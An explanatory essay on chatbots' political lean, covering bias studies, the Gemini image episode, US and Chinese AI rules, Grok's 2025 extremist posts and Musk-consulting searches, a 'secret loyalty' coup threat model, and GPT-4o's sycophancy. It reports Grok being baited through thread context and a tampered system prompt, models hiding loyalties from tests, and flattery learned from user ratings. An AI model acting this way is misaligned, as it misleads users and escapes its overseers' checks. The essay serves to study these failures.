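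For the Princeton study *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), 160 ChatGPT users asked election questions from their own accounts in the last days before the midterms. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. When ChatGPT could use its memory of earlier conversations, its answers shifted very slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. This kind of lean has little to do with the developer's politics, since it went in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans.

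Researchers in Sweden had six models write just over 148,000 texts on 107 issues before the country's 2026 election. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the models usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics and favoured no single party. Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. Bastiaan Bruinsma, one of the researchers, linked this to Elon Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views.

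A model can also treat two sides differently without openly taking one. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models matched requests about 50 pairs of subjects, such as Obama and Reagan. GPT-5.5 listed ten charges when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered narrower criticisms of certain laws and movements.

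Phan and colleagues scored each pair of answers for similar tone and framing, and each answer for how fully it helped. Models from the main companies scored between 25% and 47% on the first measure, where 100% would mean no difference in treatment. Musk's company had both the highest and lowest average scores among these models, with 67.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 48.4% for Grok 4.3. The scores measure unequal treatment in either direction, so a low score alone is not evidence of a left lean.

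An owner's politics evidently don't pass into a model automatically. Musk owned the company throughout, yet raters saw a left slant in Grok in 2025 and Convovo found a strong preference for Republicans in 2026. Of the developers in these studies, Musk has also been the most open about wanting his model to share his views. Molloy (2026), in *Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias*, accordingly calls Musk, whom Vance exempted, "the one guy who's been caught doing it".

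### Why the wording of a question changes the result

Many early studies gave chatbots questionnaires written for people, such as the Political Compass test, which scores respondents on a left–right scale and a libertarian–authoritarian scale. Chatbots' scores on these tests are unstable. On a contested question, a language model may give several answers almost the same probability, so small changes in wording can change their ranking. An option's letter and its place in the list also affect the probabilities.

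In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) wrote 79 scenarios about conflicts between two countries and asked models which country had acted more justifiably, then which had acted less justifiably. A model with a real preference should name a different country each time. In 48 scenarios, the answers failed to reverse in at least 70% of model-language combinations, so they based their main results on the other 31.

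Forcing a model to choose between "A" and "B" also shows little about what a user would read if the model is unlikely to start its reply with either. In English, the fine-tuned version of the French model Mistral gave "A" and "B" a combined probability of only 9%. The other 91% went to other ways of starting a reply, perhaps including a refusal to choose.

A score near the centre can mislead too. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) proposes that very small models may look moderate because they barely respond to the content of the statements.

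Researchers can reduce these problems by asking the same question in many ways. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used 72 versions of each political statement and sampled 30 answers to each. Results still depend on the choice of method. Buyl and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was among the more internationally minded Chinese models, while Bladon and Bent found that a smaller version of it was by far the most favourable to China.

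### Where a lean enters

Pretraining text is the earliest possible source of a chatbot's political lean. Ceron and colleagues sampled the training data of three open models and used other language models to classify the documents by political lean. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right, but there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. They also compared the text with the models' positions on eight policy issues, including migration and welfare, and found an average correlation of 0.88, out of a maximum of 1. Most of the models that had only been pretrained already leaned the same way as their data.

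That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the pretraining datasets were so similar (their average correlation was 0.96) that each model would probably have matched another model's data almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues also stress that they measured an association and did not test whether changing the data would change the model.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining Llama 2, an open model, on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 news articles scripted by the government, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Training on other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect.

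Waight and colleagues also found more than 3.1 million documents in an open training dataset that shared long passages with news scripted or curated by the Chinese state. These documents made up 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese text and were about 41 times as numerous as those from Chinese Wikipedia. State media's share is much higher in some languages, reaching up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). The studies of the Pravda network mostly found propaganda arriving through web searches, whereas the experiment by Waight and colleagues shows that propaganda can change a model's weights. The ideology in this case belongs to a government, and the developer may not share it or know it is there.

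Developers can also instill values deliberately and openly by making political choices about training text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) states that the developers of this multilingual European model filter Russian state propaganda out of its training data.

Fine-tuning is the next possible source of political lean. Bladon and Bent compared seven models, each from a different company, before and after fine-tuning. They measured preferences in log-odds, ln(*P*(A)/*P*(B)), where A and B are the two countries being compared. A score of 0 means no preference. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 for China, statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Afterwards it scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

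The three Western companies' models all moved against China, and three of the four Chinese companies' models moved towards it. With only seven companies, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. Fine-tuning clearly changed Qwen, but there is only weak evidence that models generally lean towards their developers' side.

Bladon and Bent conclude that this kind of bias starts in fine-tuning, whereas Ceron and colleagues think that pretraining already sets the direction. The two findings are compatible, because the first concerns favoured countries and the second domestic policy. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that a pretrained model may have preferences that multiple-choice questions don't reveal. Ceron and colleagues found that fine-tuning data contained fewer political documents than pretraining data but was more skewed,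 with up to 6.28 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Pretraining could therefore produce a weak lean that fine-tuning makes stronger and more consistent.

If so, the lean in the fine-tuning data still needs an explanation. Progressive staff or raters are one possible cause, but Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found a lean without them. The researchers studied reward models, which score another model's outputs during reinforcement learning. They first tested three existing reward models trained on human preferences, and all three scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones on the same topics.

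Then they trained their own reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They trained models of three sizes on each of four collections of everyday, encyclopaedic and scientific facts, and 11 of the 12 resulting models preferred the left-leaning statements. Larger models usually leaned further left. The preference was strong on labour unions but weaker or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

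The researchers checked the facts for political content. At most about 2% of any collection was political, and they had removed those items before training. They also trained a very simple model, which could learn little besides style, to check whether false statements and right-leaning ones shared stylistic features such as more negative words. Style might explain the result for one collection but not for the other three, so the cause remains unknown. A model may have learned in pretraining that people who write accurately about science also tend to write from the left, or the left-leaning statements may have contained more true claims. Musk's first premise requires that someone trained a model to lie, which a left lean alone does not prove.

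There is less evidence on written principles, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. The closest test is the second half of Phan and colleagues' study. They listed 38 techniques of slanted writing, had another AI system use the list to score answers, and used reinforcement learning to reward balanced and helpful answers. About 1,000 training prompts raised a small Qwen model's average consistency from 36.3% to 78.3%, higher than any company's model they tested. Written standards can clearly change a model's politics when they are used to score its answers during training. The result also weakens any claim that developers cannot control whether a model is politically even-handed.

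A system prompt alone did less. Phan and colleagues tested the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic publishes for Claude and found that they made its tone more consistent but its answers less helpful, so the average stayed about the same. Grok's extremist posts in 2025 suggest that a few lines in a system prompt can do more to make a chatbot less even-handed.

These studies give good evidence that training text and fine-tuning both shape a model's politics. They give much less evidence that developers intend the result, which Vance's argument about ideology depends on. Many of the newer studies also call for caution because they use language models to judge what counts as slanted, and any political lean in those models would shift what they rate as centrist.

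### Gemini's historical images

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini asked for pictures of historical figures and received Vikings, popes and American Founding Fathers of implausible races or sexes. Google had intended the value behind these images but disowned the result, and it suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people.

Image generators had tended to draw nearly every doctor or chief executive as a white man, and Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google executive, said at the time that the tuning had not accounted for requests where showing a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

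The users who asked Gemini for pictures of Vikings had done nothing wrong, and nobody wanted the false pictures it produced. Google did mean to teach Gemini to value variety, and the pictures would not have appeared otherwise, so the case supports the ideology explanation better than most of the measurements do. But Google never intended Gemini to apply that value to medieval Scandinavia. Gemini did so because its training rewarded variety without teaching it when variety was inappropriate. Google could have prevented the failure by dropping the goal, or by keeping it and testing a few dozen historical requests.

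### Two governments' rules

President Donald Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), uses the Gemini images to argue for regulation, describing them as the work of a model that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a non-partisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

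The order lets vendors satisfy the transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and says agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights where practicable. The White House budget office issued detailed guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. If a vendor breaks the contract terms and fails to fix the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the system.

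China's rules cover far more of the market. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". The twelve official values include patriotism, harmony, freedom and democracy, as the Communist Party interprets them. A 2024 technical standard calls for companies to test their models with thousands of questions. It also limits how often a model may refuse ordinary questions on subjects such as China's political system and history, so a company can't comply by having its model refuse all questions on these subjects.

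| | US order | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China |
| What answers must be | Truthful, neutral and non-partisan | In keeping with core socialist values |
| What the rule singles out | DEI | Subversion of state power and attacks on the socialist system, among other content |
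| How officials check | Vendors' documents and contract terms | Security assessments and registration for services that could sway public opinion |
| Main sanction | Loss of the contract, plus removal costs | Warnings, orders to correct and suspension of the service |

China's rule openly prescribes a doctrine, so a developer that follows it deliberately gives its chatbot the state's values, whatever its staff believe. A Chinese chatbot that praises the Party is therefore not misaligned, and people who object to its answers are objecting to behaviour its developer intended.

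The US order is harder to classify. Much of its wording is symmetrical, and nothing in it requires conservative answers. A vendor could comply by treating both sides alike, roughly as Phan and colleagues trained their model to do. But the only dogma the order names is DEI, and it lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts DEI brings into a model. Researchers also study both empirically, so a model that reports the research fairly might satisfy the order's first principle and violate the second. Trump's remarks at the signing were less even-handed. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), he told the audience that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models".

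Buyl and colleagues argue that nobody can define ideological neutrality well enough to enforce it, which leaves neutrality rules open to political abuse. They would rather have governments require openness about design choices and prevent a few companies from dominating the market. The US order's disclosure provisions partly provide that openness. The effect of its neutrality principle depends on who enforces it. If agencies cancelled contracts over a left lean and ignored an equally large right lean, the order would in practice favour a doctrine too.

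The ban on encoding judgements also covers only what developers do intentionally. It would apply to a company that told its model to favour one party, but not clearly to a lean that came from web text or to the one Fulay and colleagues produced by training on facts.

### From a slanted answer to a catastrophe

A chatbot's political lean can do harm even if the model never goes rogue. Phan and colleagues cite an experiment with 935 voters in which short conversations with chatbots reduced support for Trump among roughly a fifth of his supporters. A company or government that controlled a dominant chatbot could use that influence deliberately, which is the risk Vance describes. The risk is serious, but it comes from people with too much power over information, and a perfectly obedient model would make it worse.

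Musk's argument is the one that links political lean to misalignment, but the studies of political lean barely test it. Much of the slant they measured is in emphasis or unequal effort, which a model can learn without learning to say anything false. The version of Llama 2 trained on scripted Chinese news falsely denied that China was an autocracy, but it may have been repeating what it had absorbed rather than lying. HAL, by contrast, knew the truth and had orders to hide it. To reproduce that, a developer would have to reward a model for contradicting something it had already learned was true. China's rule seems more likely to do this than the American companies' training, since models learn about forbidden subjects from foreign text and then have to answer as the state requires.

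The US order links political lean to catastrophe more directly, citing a model that told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. If a system in charge of weapons reasoned that way, its politics would be a safety problem. But the model was answering a contrived question, and answers to such questions are the most sensitive to wording. Nobody has shown that a model that gives this answer would act on it.

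Some evidence suggests that the effects of political training spread to other behaviour. Before Phan and colleagues retrained their Qwen model, its choices between imaginary outcomes implied a lower value for the lives of every non-white group than for those of white people. Training it to treat left and right alike brought these values much closer to equal, although none of the training was about the worth of lives. This effect was benign, but it makes Musk's second premise more plausible, because a change in the other direction might also spread. A study of the Chinese model DeepSeek hints at a harmful version of the effect. It found more security flaws in the model's code when requests mentioned politically sensitive groups.

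To test Musk's claim properly, researchers would need two copies of one model. They would reward one copy for political statements it had already learned were false and the other for true ones, then check whether the first deceived people more often than the second on tasks unrelated to politics.

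## Grok's extremist posts of 2025

Anyone on X, Elon Musk's social network, can tag @grok in a post and ask a question, and Grok replies in a public post. On 8 July 2025, some of those replies praised Hitler. Developers' ideology and misuse are both plausible explanations, because xAI had just told Grok to give less weight to political correctness and extremists were encouraging such replies.

### Changes to the system prompt

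xAI's changes to Grok's system prompt had caused trouble since at least February. That month, users found a line telling Grok to ignore any source that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", as Fortune (2025) reported. Babuschkin also said that Musk had no part in it, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

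On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt again. Grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim that the country sponsors the killing of white farmers. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had earlier accused its leaders of pushing for such a genocide. SpaceDaily reported that when a user asked Grok why it kept raising the subject, it replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to.

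A chatbot's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but xAI partly confirmed this one. The company said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". xAI promised to publish its system prompts, tighten the review and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It did not say who had made the change, so the motive is unknown.

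The July changes were official. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that Grok had often contradicted Musk's politics, for instance on immigration and transgender people. In June, Grok correctly told a user that right-wing political violence in America had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. He then asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use as training material. Czopek found many false claims among the replies, such as that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man.

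On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Two days later xAI added lines to the system prompt telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them.

The New York Times later tested the effect of such lines by running Grok with the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates and putting 41 political questions to each version. When asked which side had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer with the May prompt but answered with the July prompt. According to the technology site The Decoder, the Times concluded that xAI had systematically pushed Grok's answers to the right. The reporters used the developer interface, not X, but the comparison is still good because they could vary the instructions without waiting for xAI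 to train a new model.

### How the July posts happened

xAI blames a different set of instructions. It says that an update to software around Grok, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, added a block of old instructions that the company had stopped using. Engineers looked for the harmful ones by ablation, which means removing parts of a system one at a time to see what changes, and settled on three lines. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its response. The last told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

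When Grok replies on X, its input includes its system prompt, the post that tagged it and earlier posts in the thread. If the system prompt includes an instruction to match the thread's tone, whoever writes the thread partly controls the reply. Grok might answer an ordinary user's joke with a joke, but it could also answer a neo-Nazi's post with extremist content.

The best-known exchange began when a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg described children who had died in floods at a Texas summer camp as "future fascists". Grok applied the name to a woman in a screenshot, apparently from a 2021 TikTok video unrelated to the floods. It then commented on the surname with "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme.

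Users asked what the phrase meant, and Grok said that people with such surnames kept turning up in "extreme leftist activism". One user asked which twentieth-century figure could best deal with the problem, and Grok named Hitler. When another asked why, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps as effective. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that neo-Nazi accounts elsewhere goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust. As a thread grew, each new request followed more hateful text, some of it written by Grok. xAI says the instructions made Grok reinforce leanings that users had already triggered, "including any hate speech in the same X thread". The company switched off Grok's replies at about 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, 16 hours after the update.

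Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. That explains how far the posts went better than it explains how they began. The troll account was bait, but CBS News reports that Grok made its remark about the surname before users asked about it, so nobody had to persuade it to make the first antisemitic post.

Baiting alone can make a poorly protected model produce extremist posts. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and within a day users had it praising Hitler, without any known instruction like xAI's. Chatbots since then have had much more safety training. xAI's instructions most likely weakened the effect of that training, so that baiting worked again.

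The posts also affected answers from Grok 4, a newer model that xAI released on 9 July. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web because it had none, and found the viral posts in which the earlier Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", a character from a video game. xAI then instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. Willison, a software developer who documents such changes on his blog, quotes the instruction in full. As with the Pravda network, the material reached the model through search, not training.

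### What xAI admitted and what outsiders infer

xAI apologised and admitted that its own instructions had led Grok to produce hate speech. It deleted the old block, reran simulations of the threads that had caused trouble and added checks before release. It did not accept that anything was wrong with the model, and described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model".

Members of Congress doubted this. In a letter quoted in Jewish Insider's *Lawmakers demand answers from Musk over antisemitic Grok AI screeds* (2025), they asked why a reasonable observer shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected "biases or patterns embedded in its training data and model weights". Jewish Insider later reported that xAI's head of legal affairs had replied that the posts resulted from "a bug, plain and simple".

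The ablation can't settle this disagreement. If the posts stop when engineers remove a line, that line was necessary, but it might have made a differently trained model merely rude. The instructions didn't mention Jews or Hitler, so the associations came from somewhere else, and the obvious candidate is pretraining on unfiltered internet text. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, gave this kind of training as the reason when he told NPR that he was not surprised.

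Soon after Grok 4's release, a user asked it for a one-word answer on who was responsible for mass migration to the West, and it blamed Jews, according to The New York Times' *Musk's chatbot started spouting Nazi propaganda. That's not the worst part* (2025). xAI had already deleted the old instructions, so the answer suggests that they were not the whole problem, though a single answer to a loaded question is weak evidence. Emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad example has broad effects, may also have contributed, but nobody outside xAI knows whether the company trained Grok on the statements Musk had collected.

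xAI's account also leaves out the "politically incorrect" line of 6 July. The line was in the prompt while the posts appeared, and xAI removed it the same day, which suggests that somebody there suspected it. Outsiders have mostly treated that line as a cause, while xAI blames the similar one in the old block. Both could have contributed.

xAI's revised prompt still told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, but now required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The article traces the whole affair to Musk's efforts to build his politics into Grok. This convincingly explains why xAI wrote such instructions, but it doesn't show that Musk or anyone else at xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler, and no one there is known to have wanted that. If xAI's own explanation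 is true, the old instructions returned by accident, though someone at the company had originally written them on purpose.

### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

A few days after the posts, users noticed that Grok 4 was consulting Musk's views before answering some questions. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine, 54 of the 64 citations in its answer concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). TechCrunch found similar behaviour on other contested subjects, including immigration and abortion, but Grok didn't consult Musk's views when asked about the best kind of mango.

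Willison (2025), in *Grok*, doubts that Grok had a hidden instruction to follow its owner's line, though that would be the simplest explanation. He asked Grok 4 to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict. Its displayed reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel". But the system prompt, which Grok readily repeated when he asked, did not mention Musk's opinions and told Grok to search for sources representing all parties.

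Willison's best guess is that Grok connected the facts that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, so it often looked up Musk's opinion when asked for its own. Grok's response to a different wording supports this guess. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ignored the one-word limit and wrote a long comparison of both sides' arguments. The behaviour also varied between attempts. Another user got the answer "Palestine" after Grok searched for its own past statements.

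xAI's explanation on 15 July was nearly the same as Willison's. The model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, the company said, and then looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis. It also noted that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025). A company wouldn't need to fix the model if an instruction had caused the trouble.

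A third possibility is that xAI's fine-tuning or reinforcement learning favoured answers that Musk would like, which led to the searches. A published system prompt can't rule this out, and at the time xAI had released no technical documentation about Grok 4's training. On the available evidence, though, inference by the model is the best explanation. This is uncomfortable for both sides of the argument about ideology, because the owner's politics shaped the answers, as critics feared, but apparently nobody built them into the model. A well-known owner with strong opinions may be enough to produce this effect, provided that training has left the model inclined to favour its maker's views.

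### Permissiveness and demand

After July, xAI continued to offer features that more cautious companies refused to offer. On Grok's website, 404 Media found the prompts for several of the chatbot's optional personas, including a romantic anime character and a "crazy conspiracist" whose prompt says it has wild theories "about anything and everything". In these personas, extreme content was part of the product. xAI had also released an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode for sexual material.

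Around the start of 2026, X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people, mostly women and in some cases children, into sexualised images, and it often complied. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers and later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The users were misusing the system, but they could do so only because xAI had released a permissive tool. The public setting probably made the problem worse, because anyone reading a thread could see a successful request and learn what to ask for. More requests also gave xAI, which competes on permissiveness, more evidence of demand. Nobody has measured how strong this effect was. Unlike the July posts, the images raise little doubt about what the model was doing, since it gave users what they had asked for.

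### A developer who wants a loyal model

The May incident raises the question of what a more skilled and patient insider could do. In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that the leader of an AI company could give its systems secret loyalties. A secretly loyal model would behave normally in tests and everyday use while working to help one person gain or keep power.

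Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, explains the reasoning in an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan. Even dictators need soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part in a coup. If AI systems replace them, that obstacle disappears, and whoever sets the systems' loyalties decides whom they obey. A president might be able to demand obedient military robots openly, and possibly legally. A company's leader has no such authority, so the loyalty would have to be secret. The leader could have AI systems build it into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to the generation after that.

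Not every system would need to be loyal. Coups often succeed when a minority convinces everyone else that it has already won. Davidson thinks 10% could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

Davidson uses Musk as his example of the motive. He says that Musk alters Grok's prompts "in a totally shameless way" to promote political views he likes, and that people who control influential AI systems will naturally be tempted to use them to gain a bit more power. He distinguishes this from the much more extreme decision to build in a secret loyalty, which many leaders might never take. He estimates a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, by either route, but calls the figure "very made up".

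The Grok incidents support the claim about motive better than the claim that a leader could act on it without being caught. Users discovered February's instruction by reading the prompt, and the May change became obvious within hours because it showed up in answers about baseball. Davidson agrees that hiding a loyalty in today's unreliable models would be very hard. Records of the training data might survive, and a new test could expose the loyalty years later. A military would also use hundreds of different AI systems, and the company's model would have to bring them under the leader's control. But a loyalty in the weights could not be read like a line in a prompt, and experiments with planted backdoors have already hidden simpler behaviour there.

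Filan (2025), in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, raises the main objection. A model that can hide its loyalty to a leader from everyone else might also be hiding its own aims from the leader. Anyone who built such a model would therefore have reason to fear it and might not dare to put it in charge of an army.

Davidson replies that a model can be able to deceive without being disposed to. A company might have watched the model closely throughout training and found no sign of unwanted aims. It might also have internal tests the model had never seen, which a model coached to pass outsiders' tests could still fail. Filan answers that even a 5% chance of being wrong should deter a company leader who already has a comfortable life, especially since a coup would require spreading the model more widely than the company otherwise would. Davidson concedes that a leader who was really worried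 about misalignment would hesitate, but he expects companies to deploy their models widely anyway because they won't be worried enough.

The objection is strongest against a leader who understands the danger, so it offers little protection against leaders who don't. xAI didn't foresee what a few old lines in a prompt would do. A company with so little control over its model has good reason not to trust it with a coup, but its leader may not see the risk. Government customers may not be much more careful. Within days of the July posts, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract to use a version of Grok, and a group of House Democrats raised concerns about Musk's potential influence on the programme, according to Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* (2025). There is no evidence that xAI has given Grok a secret loyalty.

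Training a model to be more obedient would not help, because a secretly loyal model already does what its developer intends, and the developer is the one misusing it. Davidson would rather have at least two companies supply the military, so that their models could check each other for hidden loyalties and one company's system could shut down a robot that the other controlled.

### The four questions

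The incidents have different causes, even though they involve the same company.

| | May posts | July posts | Grok 4's searches | Secret loyalty (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone want the harm? | Unknown, though someone wanted Grok to raise the subject | Some users did; no one at xAI is known to have | No | Yes, the leader |
| Did the developer mean to instil the value? | No, according to xAI | It wanted bluntness and distrust of the media, not antisemitism | No, according to xAI | Yes |
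| Would it have happened with honest users and no doctrine? | Honest users did get the replies, but only because someone pushed a political message | Perhaps a few posts, but probably not on that scale | Probably, with any owner whose views were well known | No |
| What would have prevented it? | A review that one person could not bypass | Different instructions, tests on hostile threads or a filter on posts | Different training | Outside audits and divided control |

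The July answers are the least certain. xAI says it normally tests Grok's prompt against the kinds of people who use X, and testing the old instructions on a few hostile threads would probably have revealed the problem. xAI could also have screened replies for hate speech before posting them, which it promised to do only on the evening of 8 July. A filter would have stopped most of the harm without changing Musk's politics, the users' behaviour or whatever Grok had learned in training.

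## GPT-4o and training on users' approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them. Ordinary ChatGPT users had unintentionally helped to cause it by clicking thumbs-up on replies they liked, because OpenAI used those clicks in training. By contrast, some of the users who shaped Microsoft's earlier chatbot Tay were trying to corrupt it, and extremists had to bait Grok to get the worst of its posts in July 2025.

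### The April 2025 update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that the model was calling them geniuses. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025).

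OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, came out on 2 May 2025 and has more detail. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published principles (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to the model's memory and more recent data.

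Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment. Unlike xAI with Grok's instructions, OpenAI did not describe a test that removed the changes one at a time.

The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that was bad for ordinary users.

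Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection, but the employees' account suggests the failure was easier to foresee than OpenAI's does.

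On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version, from late March, was sycophantic too. OpenAI kept it because it did not want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding. The April ratings signal therefore can't fully explain the sycophancy, though OpenAI's first account suggests that the company had used thumbs ratings in some form before.

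The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. Most of these cases can't be blamed on a version that lasted only a few days, and the list can't show how many of the crises would have happened without a chatbot.

Many researchers fear that an episode like this could become a feedback loop in which users reward flattery, training strengthens it, users come to rely on the flattering model, and their ratings go back into training. The evidence is much better for the first two steps than for the last two.

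### Users reward flattery

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with people who gave advice on the same kinds of problem. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also selected 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were in the wrong and other users judged that they were. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

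GPT-4o was already flattering users before April 2025. The version tested in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) dated from November 2024. The other models tested are also old by now, so the percentages may not describe current chatbots.

To find out how flattery affects people, the team had 800 participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One had instructions to treat the participant's behaviour as justified, and the other to treat it as unjustified. After eight exchanges, those who had talked to the approving version felt 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the other, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to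 use it again. Two further experiments, in which 1,605 people considered imaginary conflicts, gave similar results.

This shows that people prefer approval to disapproval, which is not very surprising. The critical version was instructed to call participants' actions "morally unacceptable", and the study had no neutral version for comparison, so it doesn't show how much people would prefer flattery to balanced advice from a tactful model.

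Ratings from real conversations also support this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to search more than 500,000 user-rated Claude conversations for ones that might distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a persecution story or script someone's messages to a partner. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

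In conversations where the harm seemed to have already happened, users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, while those who had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it gave much lower ones. Developers can learn about harm from a thumbs-down only if the user has noticed it.

In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The ratings users gave applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply.

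### Training strengthens what users reward

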